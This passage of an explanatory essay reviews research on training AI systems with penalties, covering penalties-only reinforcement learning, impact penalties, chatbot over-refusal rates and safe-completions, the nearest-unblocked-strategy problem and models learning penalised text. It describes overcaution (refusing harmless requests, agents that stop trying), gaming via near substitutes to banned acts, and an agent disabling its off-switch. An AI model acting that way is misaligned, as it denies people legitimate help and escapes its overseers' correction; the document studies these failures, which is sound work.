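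Many training programs subtract the average reward before each update. When all the remaining answers have a reward of −1, the average is also −1, so subtracting it makes every reward zero and the model learns nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore turned this step off.

The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a much harder competition.

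| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training with penalties alone improved the model's MATH score by 12.5 points with one attempt per problem, compared with 13.4 for PPO. It also preserved the variety of the model's answers, which the other methods reduced. With 256 attempts per problem, the penalties-only model solved as many MATH problems as before training, while the rewards-only model solved fewer. The differences on AIME are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so a rise from 46.7% to 53.3% means solving 16 problems instead of 14.

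Part of this success is to be expected, because the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong answer add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. In the example with A, B and C, suppose A leads to a wrong answer and both B and C lead to right ones. Raising the combined probability of B and C changes the logits by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, exactly as penalising A does. If training could take every possible answer into account, penalties and rewards would have the same effect on the model.

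They differ in practice because the model samples only a few answers to each problem. Suppose it produces B and receives a reward. The logits of A, B and C then change in proportion to −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03, so C becomes less likely although it is also correct. After many rewards, the model may solve the problem in only one way. A penalty on A leaves both B and C available, which helps explain why penalties preserved more variety.

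In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without writing out long reasoning first. They trained it in the mode without long reasoning. Before this training, the model solved 94.5% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt when it used long reasoning. Penalties alone brought the mode without long reasoning to 94.0%, which suggests that they gave it access to an ability the model already had. Rewards alone didn't improve that mode.

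Performance declined noticeably when penalties-only training continued for hundreds of steps. The version that gave rewards a tenth of the weight of penalties didn't have this problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long training may need some positive reinforcement, and that penalties-only training could be used as a warm-up before ordinary training.

### When penalties alone damage a model

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with another set of mathematics problems and a wider range of models. Each model trained for 300 steps on penalties only, rewards only, or both.

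| Model | Penalties only | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on another model's reasoning | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model | No steady progress, then garbled text | Guessed answers without reasoning |

All three models improved when trained with both rewards and penalties, but only the mathematics model that Zhu and colleagues had also used improved with penalties alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of reasoning data in its pretraining and conclude that the earlier finding applies only to certain models. Like Zhu and colleagues, however, they found that penalties preserved more variety than rewards and led to better results on new problems.

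They explain the garbled text as a gradual shift of probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. In many positions, only one token makes sense. Suppose "of" has a probability of 99.9% after "the square root", and thousands of unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%. When a solution containing "of" is wrong, the penalty slightly lowers the probability of "of", and the freed probability can only go to unsuitable tokens. A large correction comes only when the model picks one of these tokens and is penalized for it, which at first happens about once in a thousand times.

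Even a small chance of an unsuitable token at each position can ruin a long answer. If that chance rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the share of 1,000-token answers with at least one such token rises from about 10% to 63%. Once almost every answer is wrong, almost every answer gets the same −1, and the signal no longer indicates how the model should change.

Rewarding right answers can stop the leak early, because those answers also contain "of" and each reward raises its probability again. This may be why a tenth of the usual reward was enough to stabilise training in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues got the best results on new problems when they gave rewards half the weight of penalties.

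Abdolmaleki and colleagues found the reference term essential, but neither group in the mathematics experiments used one for penalties-only training, and Zhu and colleagues report that leaving it out improved their results. A likely reason is that their model generated new answers in each round, so once it stopped making a mistake, it was no longer penalised for it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues drew rejected outputs from the reference model, so training could keep penalising an output that the current model would no longer produce. Generating new answers gives some protection against collapse, but not always enough, since Qwen3-8B-Base still produced garbled text.

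### Why near misses teach more

A language model, like the kitchen robot, learns more from a "no" to a likely answer than from a "no" to an unlikely one. Rejecting an absurd answer therefore teaches the model very little, because it would hardly ever have given that answer.

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) measures the effect of near misses on multiple-choice questions. One question asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is table salt, and salt water is a near miss. The method trains a copy of a language model to imitate wrong answers. It then answers a new question by comparing the probabilities that an ordinary model and this copy assign to each option.

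Suppose the ordinary model assigns a probability of 0.020 to salt water and 0.015 to table salt, so it would choose salt water. The copy trained on rejected outputs assigns them 0.060 and 0.010. Dividing the ordinary model's probabilities by the copy's gives 0.33 for salt water and 1.5 for table salt, so the system chooses table salt. The copy's training resembles ordinary imitation and involves no penalties. The rejections count against an output only when the system divides by the copy's probabilities.

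The first tests used Mistral-7B, an open model, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Training on 6,615 right answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding a copy of the model trained on one wrong answer per question raised it to 81%. Much of the gain came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, when accuracy rose by nearly 15 points in only eight updates. The two models together worked almost as well without the extra training on right answers.

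Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. Wrong options for the same question worked best, followed by answers to other science questions and then by unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano". Even the unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%, and it can't have taught the model any missing facts because it contained nothing about science. They conclude that the pretrained model already contained the facts, and that training on wrong answers made them easier to use.

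The system might also learn differences between right and wrong options that are unrelated to whether they are correct. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. People wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the system may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text. The method is also hard to use for writing new text, so Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple choice.

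Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, extended the idea of near misses to whole mathematical solutions. They trained a model to write wrong but convincing solutions, rewarding it most for well-formatted ones with coherent reasoning and a wrong final answer. In one example, a reward model scored such a solution at +3.34, slightly above a correct solution at +3.21 and far above an ordinary wrong solution at −3.13.

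Di and colleagues then used these solutions to train other models that had already been through reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised its average score across seven tests by about 2%. Convincing mistakes were the only kind of rejected answer that improved all three models they tested. This is evidence that convincing mistakes are useful, but not that rejections alone are enough, because they paired each mistake with a correct solution.

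### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

Di and colleagues trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which adjusts a language model to human choices without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with an answer's reward replaced by how much more likely training has made that answer. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × [log(p(w)/R(w)) − log(p(l)/R(l))]),

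where w is the winning answer, l is the losing one, p is the trained model's probability and R is the reference model's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start with a probability of 0.30, and all other answers together have 0.40. After training, the preferred answer is at 0.20, the rejected answer at 0.02 and the others at 0.78. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen, but the model gives the preferred answer less often than before.

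Razin and colleagues call this effect *likelihood displacement*. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings and similar representations in the network, so lowering the probability of "Never" may also lower that of "No". The freed probability can then go to an answer with the opposite meaning. Training against a near miss carries the same risk, because a convincing mistake shares most of its wording with the right solution.

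Ren and Sutherland describe a related *squeezing effect*, which occurs when training penalises an answer that was already unlikely. Suppose the model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.70, the preferred answer 0.25 and the rejected answer 0.05. Lowering the log-probability of the rejected answer changes the three logits in proportion to +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The most likely answer has gained more probability than the rejected answer lost, and the preferred answer's probability has fallen by more than a quarter.

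DPO also raises the probability of the winner, and with three independent answers this would more than make up for the loss. In a language model, the answers consist of many tokens and share one network, so raising the winner's probability may not undo all the damage done by lowering the rejected answer's.

The result is different when the penalised answer is the model's most likely answer. In the first example, penalising A, which had a probability of 0.6, raised the probabilities of both B and C. This is another reason why penalties work better on a model's own recent answers. Those are mostly answers to which the model assigns high probability, whereas a dataset from another source may contain many rejected answers that the model would almost never produce.

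### What the answer key contributes

The mathematics experiments use only penalties during training, but the program that issues them needs the right answer to every problem to recognise wrong ones. The model doesn't receive these answers during training, so the experiments show that a model can improve without having its correct outputs reinforced, but not that people could teach a task by rejecting outputs when they don't know the answer themselves.

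The answer key also makes the feedback unusually complete, because the model is penalized for every wrong final answer it gives and never for a right one. A model that avoids all penalties therefore always gives the right final answer, just as the robot in the original kitchen could avoid every "no" only by choosing the low shelf. Chatbot users penalize bad answers less consistently. Even in mathematics, the penalties depend only on the final answer, so a right answer reached through faulty reasoning goes unpenalized.

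The results at 256 attempts suggest that penalties mainly improved abilities the model already had. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training raises its success rate to 80%, it becomes much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 hardly changes. On MATH, penalties raised the success rate at one attempt by 12.5 points and left the rate at 256 attempts at 96.9%.

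Tang and colleagues found some evidence that penalties also lead to new reasoning. They counted short sequences of tokens that had not appeared earlier in training, and models trained only on penalties produced the largest share. But a new sequence isn't necessarily useful, and garbled text would also score highly on this measure.

The model also didn't have to learn from the penalties what task to do. Each prompt in Zhu and colleagues' experiments contained a mathematics problem, with instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Pretraining had already given the model a strong tendency to respond to such a prompt with a solution, and the penalties then influenced which solution it gave. They couldn't separate the goal of solving the problem from that of matching the answer key, because both lead to the same answer whenever the key is right.

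Learning an unfamiliar goal would be a harder test. Suppose a developer wants every solution to end with a phrase from a language she has invented, and rejects any that doesn't without explaining why. If the model would produce the phrase once in a billion attempts, eight attempts at each of 7,500 problems give it 60,000 chances per pass through the data. It would need almost 17,000 passes, on average, to produce the phrase once. Until then, training would only move probability from one wrong ending to another.

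## Behaviour that avoids every penalty and misses the goal

A developer who rejects every solution that lacks her invented phrase will keep rejecting solutions until the learner includes it. Many penalties are easier to avoid, because the learner can avoid them all without doing what the developer wanted. For example, an agent can do nothing, a chatbot can refuse to answer, and a capable optimiser can switch to a close substitute for the forbidden act.

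### Doing nothing

Suppose the household robot's owner wants it to avoid breaking things but doesn't want to list every object in the house. She can use an *impact penalty*, which grows with the amount of change the robot causes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures this change against a *baseline*, such as the state the house would be in if the robot had done nothing.

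A robot that does nothing matches this baseline exactly, so its penalty is 0. No other policy can do better, and a robot with no other signal might as well stay on its charger. To make an agent act, Krakovna and colleagues add a reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline.

The number β sets the weight of the impact penalty. In one example, the shortest route across a room runs through a vase. In another, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose the shortcut is worth 1 point and the omelette 50, and breaking the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 5. With β = 1, the shortcut scores −4 after the penalty and the omelette 45, so the agent walks around the vase and breaks the eggs. With β below 0.2 it breaks the vase too, and with β above 10 it makes no omelette. The penalty is the same for both kinds of breakage, so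 the agent can distinguish them only because its task reward includes the omelette.

The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the baseline is the starting state, every later change counts as damage, including changes the agent didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. In another test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it could fall and break, then put the vase back because it breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, which counts each change only once. But they note that this method would fail for an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing there means crashing, which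 would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. They give the agent extra goals, generated at random, and have it estimate the value Q of pursuing each one. The penalty for action a in state s is

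Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where the sum runs over the extra goals i. Breaking a cup affects every goal that involves cups, so it can carry a penalty even if none of the extra goals is the owner's. Five random goals were enough in their tests. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent that expected people to switch it off could disable the switch without a penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve.

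In their method, a strong penalty can also outweigh the reward for the task. They divide the penalty by the total value of the extra goals when the agent does nothing, then multiply it by a weight λ. Reaching the target earns 1 point but ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any of the extra goals and receives a penalty of λ. Finishing the task is therefore worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at their usual setting of 0.67. With λ above 1, the agent never finishes, whereas the robot that jumped into a pit did so to end its episode early.

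In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out that impact penalties also discourage changes people want. A robot sent to get coffee might buy it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine. They also explain that doing nothing is often a sensible default because people have usually arranged their homes to suit themselves, so most changes would make things worse.

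A robot can learn what its owner wants from the state of the house. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that the owner has taken care not to break it. A vase in a corner that nobody passes reveals little, because it would probably be intact even if she didn't care about it. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that she wants apples picked, which is positive evidence about her goal that an impact penalty doesn't provide.

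Most of this research uses very small simulated worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied Turner and colleagues' penalty to SafeLife, which is still a grid game but has randomly generated levels and actions whose effects spread over time. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents, whose surroundings nobody can observe completely.

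### Language models that stop trying

Language models can also learn to do nothing. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write mathematical proofs that a program checks step by step. In one version, the only signal was a penalty for each step that produced an error. Success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Penalties alone worked better for Zhu and colleagues' mathematics model, presumably because a missing answer also counted as wrong and so incurred the penalty.

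Li and Shi's main remedy is to reward the outcome as well and to penalise only specific actions that a program can recognise, such as deleting a database. They tested this on a smaller model working at a computer's command line. Harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the model had not become passive. It solved only about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% without the penalty, a difference within the noise. This test therefore can't show how much the penalty would reduce a more capable model's performance.

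The choice of rules also matters. In a simulated airline's customer service, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the model to stop making the risky calls. Rules that matched the job, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, removed this problem but didn't beat training on the outcome alone. Li and Shi explain that such rules can show which changes are allowed, but not which the customer wants.

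They also give the model credit for the right action, so that it has something to do instead of the wrong one. The credit has no effect unless the model tries that action. In one task, the model had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. It never did this under any of the reward schemes, but it learned the task perfectly after a single demonstration.

A penalty can also make agents do less. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%). The paper also tested automatic reports of the errors that an agent's changes had caused. The results suggest that these reports can help agents keep granting favours while choosing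 safer ways to do them.

### Refusing to answer

A chatbot can do the equivalent of nothing by refusing. Suppose a harmful answer costs it c points, a helpful answer to a harmless request earns 1 point, and a refusal earns 0. If the request has a probability p of being harmful, answering is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × c,

so the chatbot should answer only if p is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 9, it answers when the risk is below 10%, and with c = 99, only when the risk is below 1%. If nobody rewards helpful answers, the first term disappears, and refusing is best whenever there is any risk at all.

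*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this problem in an assistant trained at Anthropic. According to a follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers compared pairs of answers for helpfulness in one dataset and for harmlessness in another. For the harmlessness dataset, the crowdworkers wrote requests that were likely to provoke harmful answers. A bare refusal can easily win a comparison on harmlessness alone, even if a careful answer would have been more useful. Training on both datasets made the assistant significantly less harmful, but it also tended to evade sensitive questions that it could have answered safely.

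Developers now measure both failures to refuse harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports separate tests on requests that break the company's rules and on harmless requests. A harmless request might sound alarming, like a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first test and zero on the second.

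The table combines the system card's figures with those in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for a model from November 2025. The first column of figures is 100% minus the rate of harmless responses.

| Model | Harmful responses to forbidden requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.73% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 0.13% |
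| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.23% |

From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, harmful responses fell by about four fifths and needless refusals rose by about three quarters, although the tests in the two documents may differ. The review describes the new refusal rate as acceptable because most of the refusals were in areas such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

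The two rates for Opus 4.5 are almost equal, but the number of mistakes of each kind may be very different in actual use. If 1% of a million sensitive requests were harmful, Opus 4.5 would give 22 harmful responses and about 2,300 needless refusals at these rates.

The two errors don't always trade off against each other. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among its recent models. But in cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's coding tool, reported a month earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor and also refused more harmless ones. Models now make so few mistakes on the standard tests that Anthropic has added experimental sets of harder requests, both malicious and harmless.

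OpenAI changed the reward itself when it trained GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answered fully or refused. This made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same details when the question sounded more suspicious.

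The new method judges the answer instead of the request. One grader scores its safety, s, from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a full answer to the pyrotechnics question has h = 1 and s = 0, so it earns a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, with h = 0.1 and s = 1, so it earns 0.1. An answer that withholds the details but explains the safety standards and recommends a licensed professional might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, so it earns 0.6. The best policy is therefore to give as much help as is safe. If a refusal had h = 0, it would earn no more than the dangerous answer, so it matters that the helpfulness grader also gives credit for clear explanations and safer alternatives.

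Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of this method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, with 90% of its answers rated safe compared with 85%, and was more helpful in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%, but those two models also differ in many other ways. GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. On questions related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as having moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

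*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Its method keeps the model's decision to refuse but makes the response more constructive.

### The nearest permitted substitute

Rewarding a task gives the agent a reason to act, but if the reward is slightly wrong, the penalties have to block every bad way of earning it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that penalties often fail to do this. When developers forbid the plan that a system ranks highest, its next choice may be a very similar plan that falls just outside the ban.

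Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its developers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine and, after further bans, to a new drug that isn't on any list. When the developers forbid it to give anyone drugs, it plans to pay people to do it instead, and later to run an advertising campaign for heroin.

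The same thing can happen in the kitchen. Suppose the robot's reward depends only on how quickly it clears the table, but its owner also wants her cups to stay unbroken.

| Where the cups go | Robot's score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Into the bin | 10 | −10 |
| Out of the window | 9 | −10 |
| Into the laundry basket | 8 | −5 |
| Under the sofa | 7 | −5 |
| Into the sink | 4 | +5 |

The robot starts by putting the cups in the bin, so the owner adds a 100-point penalty for doing that. It then throws them out of the window, which scores only 1 point less than the bin did before the penalty. Two more penalties move it to the laundry basket and then the sofa, and a fourth moves it to the sink. It seems to have learned what she wants until it works out how to open the oven. Hiding the cups there scores 6, so it starts doing that instead.

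In the original kitchen, the robot could find the right place by elimination because it had a complete list of candidates. Here the list grows as the robot becomes more capable, and several harmful options earn more reward than the good one. Yudkowsky expects the problem when a system searches for whatever best achieves its goal, has too many options for people to check, and has a goal that doesn't fully capture what they value. In noughts and crosses, designers can check every square. Chess is too large for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need to keep banning bad moves.

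The essay relies mainly on this thought experiment and on an analogy with people who respond to a new law by doing something that barely complies with it. A reader's comment on a later post gives a real example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which played a naval wargame. Several times, the organisers changed the rules and Eurisko found a strategy close to the one they had blocked.

That later post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, suggests treating bans as examples of a more general rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one, and the owner bans those too. The robot could infer from these bans that it shouldn't break any vases, instead of storing each ban separately.

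A preference for short explanations could lead the table-clearing robot to a similar conclusion. Suppose each separate ban takes 5 bits to describe, the rule "put cups where someone will wash them" takes 12, and the robot halves its prior for every extra bit. After two bans, a list of them takes 10 bits and is four times as probable as the rule. After three, the list takes 15 bits, and the rule is eight times as probable as the list. If the robot then follows the rule, it will avoid the sofa and the oven without further bans.

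This works only if the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives. The goal of avoiding the owner's objections fits all these bans, just as it fitted every "no" in the original kitchen. A comment on the post makes a similar point about people who reward an AI by pressing a button. The simplest explanation of the reward may be that it comes from button presses, which would give the AI a reason to get the button pressed by any means. Similarly, penalising a visible sign of misconduct can remove the sign while the misconduct continues.

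Yudkowsky doubts that a few examples would be enough. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is very complicated, and he expects the same of "low-value". This objection is weaker for language models, which learn how people use such words before anyone gives them a ban. However, even if a model understands a ban, its reward can still favour getting around it.

In the comments on the essay, a reader named Paul agrees that a system built to maximise a flawed goal minus a set of improvised penalties looks doomed, so he expects sensible developers to choose other designs. Yudkowsky answers that advanced systems will probably search for the best option in some form, whatever the design. He proposes having an AI choose among strategies that people have approved, instead of among all those they haven't forbidden.

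### Learning from penalised text

Developers may have to show a model examples of a behaviour to train against it. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model that finds and exploits a bug in its developers' code. If the developers don't know how to fix the bug, they might give the lowest possible reward to examples that exploit it. The model could then memorise the bug in order to avoid it, and later reproduce it in another context.

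Roger tested this idea on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, using passwords of 16 tokens with 26 possibilities for each token.

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. Roger used direct preference optimization to make 2,560 particular passwords much less likely than random ones after "regular".
3. He trained the model to write 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing to penalise all of them after "regular".

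The other 5% of the passwords appeared only in penalised examples. Roger measured how likely the model was to produce them after "reverse". Random guessing would give each correct token a probability of 1 in 26, or about 3.8%. The model's average was about 4.3%, or 13% higher. Over 16 tokens, this makes a whole password about seven times as likely as by chance, but the model would still need more than 10²¹ attempts on average to produce one.

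The effect was consistent across eight runs, but Roger measured it at the most favourable moment of the third step. It appeared in only some of the Pythia models, and only when he used the two prefixes and froze half of the network during the second step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary training with penalties makes models reveal what they were penalised for.

It does show that models can learn information from punished data. To make a particular password unlikely, the model has to store some information about it, and further training can teach the model to use that information to make the password likely instead. Roger adds that someone who can see the model's token probabilities could extract a secret more directly by looking for unusually unlikely tokens. Developers can protect real passwords by replacing them with invented ones in the penalised examples. A bug is harder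 to disguise, because examples that don't resemble it may not teach the model to avoid it.

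## Whether knowing what is wrong settles what is right

Suppose a model knew every act its developer would ever penalise. Whether it would also know what to pursue depends partly on what "the true goal" means, and people use that phrase in at least three ways.

### Three readings of the true goal

Suppose the household robot's owner has slept badly for weeks. At ten in the evening the robot starts to put her coffee cup away, and she says "no". The true goal could be what she wants now, which is coffee. It could be what she would endorse after calm reflection, which may be a night's sleep. Or it could be what is good for her or for everyone affected, whatever she would think.

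Her "no" is good evidence about what she wants now, weaker evidence about what she would want on reflection, and weaker still about what is good. Suppose she objects to 90% of the actions she dislikes now and, by mistake, to 10% of the others. Starting from even odds, one "no" makes it 90% likely that she dislikes the action now. Suppose also that her dislikes match her considered judgement 80% of the time, and that her considered judgement matches what is good 80% of the time. The probability that she would reject the action on reflection is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the probability that it is bad is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64. If she keeps saying "no", the probability that she dislikes the action now approaches 100%, but the probability that she would reject it on reflection can't rise above 80%, and the probability that it is bad can't rise above 68%.

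The robot therefore can't use more noes of the same kind to work out what she would want on reflection. It would need to know something about her reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a learner shouldn't treat the preferences as basic. It adds that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Someone's wish to humiliate a dinner guest can be consistent with their other preferences and still be unacceptable.

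They propose a different target, the standards that suit a system's role, which the people it affects would negotiate. On this view, the "no" about the coffee probably settles the matter for a kitchen robot, whose job is to respect it. It might not for a robot that a sleep clinic had lent her, at her request, to help her cut down on caffeine.

The third reading is the hardest to check. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, lists four things people would have to be sure of before they could trust a system to follow objective morality: that its rules are correct, that its training instilled them, that it applies them properly to particular cases, and that it approximates the result well where it can't apply them directly. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 66%. D'Alessandro also takes seriously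 the possibility that there are no objective moral truths, in which case no goal fits the third reading.

### Cheng's argument from prohibitions

Cheng's position paper reports no new experiments. It argues that people can convey what they reject much more reliably than what they prefer, in four main steps:

1. A prohibition is discrete (it applies or it doesn't), independent of other prohibitions, possible to check on its own, and stable across contexts.
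2. The prohibitions are finite in number, so people could in principle list them all.
3. Adding a prohibition only ever narrows the set of permitted answers.
4. After enough prohibitions, any answer still permitted is approximately acceptable.

Preferences, in contrast, depend on context and on one another. The right amount of detail, for example, depends on what the reader already knows, which also affects how long an answer should be and what counts as helpful. Cheng concludes that no finite set of comparisons can capture preferences.

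The first step works for simple facts. "Paris is the capital of Germany" is wrong whoever reads it, and a checker can reject it without judging tone or helpfulness. Other prohibitions are less clear-cut. Cheng counts revealing private information among the violations that people can list. But Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) point out in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* that courts have to weigh privacy against free speech, and that nobody can say in advance which will prevail. They also give an example of rules that depend on each other, in which a law against killing covers fewer cases once another law permits killing in self-defence.

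Prohibitions can change over time, just as "The shop is open" may be false on Sunday and true on Monday. Moral standards change more slowly, but Bajgar and Horenovsky want courts to be able to overrule obsolete sources so that AI systems aren't stuck with the values of an earlier century. When a court lifts a prohibition, the set of permitted actions grows again.

Whether the prohibitions are finite depends on how general they are. For 195 countries with one capital each, there are 195 right pairings of country and capital and 37,830 wrong ones, so listing the errors takes far longer than listing the truths. The general rule "do not state falsehoods" covers every error, but a model can follow it only if it already knows the 195 right pairings.

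The third step is true as long as nobody withdraws a prohibition. Cheng contrasts prohibitions with comparisons, which can conflict when people prefer answer A in one context and answer B in another. But a learner that records the context of each comparison will find no conflict here, so it can use comparisons to narrow its list of candidate goals, just as it can use prohibitions.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. If 10 of 1,000 possible outputs are good and prohibitions remove 900 bad ones, 90 of the remaining 100 are still bad. For half of the remaining outputs to be good, prohibitions would have to remove 980 of the 990 bad ones. Cheng requires only "a sufficient number" of prohibitions, but if that means enough to remove nearly everything unacceptable, the claim is true by definition.

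Cheng's best answer is that a pretrained model doesn't choose evenly among the outputs that remain. Suppose it gives the 10 good outputs a total probability of 60%, the 900 prohibited ones 35% and the other 90 bad ones 5%. Removing the prohibited outputs and rescaling the rest raises the good ones to about 92%. But if another model starts with 1% on the good outputs and 64% on those 90 bad ones, the same prohibitions raise the good ones only to about 1.5%, because its prior is different.

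### When silence is forbidden too

Cheng describes prohibitions as "cumulative and non-conflicting". This holds while the learner is free to do nothing, because a silent chatbot breaks no rule against saying things. But developers who want a useful chatbot will also forbid needless silence, and then two prohibitions can conflict. Suppose a woman tells an assistant with access to medical records that her flatmate is about to drink heavily, and the records show that he takes a drug that makes this dangerous. A rule against revealing private data forbids telling her, while a rule against leaving anyone in danger without a warning forbids an evasive answer. If she is the only person the assistant can reach, no permitted response remains. The developers must decide which wrong is worse, because a list of violation flags doesn't rank them.

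The rule against silence also shows that people can word any command as a prohibition. "Help the user" becomes "do not fail to help the user", and "put the cup on the low shelf" becomes "do not leave the cup anywhere but the low shelf". The rewording doesn't change what the learner has to do or how hard that is to learn, so the negative form alone can't explain why some training methods work better than others.

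A more useful test is whether an agent that does nothing would comply. Such an agent would comply with "do not fabricate citations" but not with "do not fail to help". Doing nothing satisfies every prohibition that passes this test, so these prohibitions can never conflict and can't give an agent a reason to act.

Cheng's evidence includes mathematics models that improved when trained on penalties alone, but those penalties came from a program that had the right answers. Cheng also presents Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, as a template for learning from prohibitions. However, part of that method trains on comparisons, in which a model picks the less harmful of two answers.

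The paper predicts that if capability consists largely in knowing what not to say, more capable models should write shorter, denser answers and agree less often with false claims. Cheng suggests testing this by measuring answer length, distinct claims per token and the rate of sycophancy. However, a model that knew more about what its readers needed would also leave out padding, so a positive result wouldn't show that negative knowledge was the cause.

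Cheng cites the writer Nassim Taleb's observation that chess grandmasters usually win by not losing. A player who never makes a losing move won't lose from an equal position, but could still draw every game. To win, the player also has to recognise the opportunities an opponent's mistakes create.

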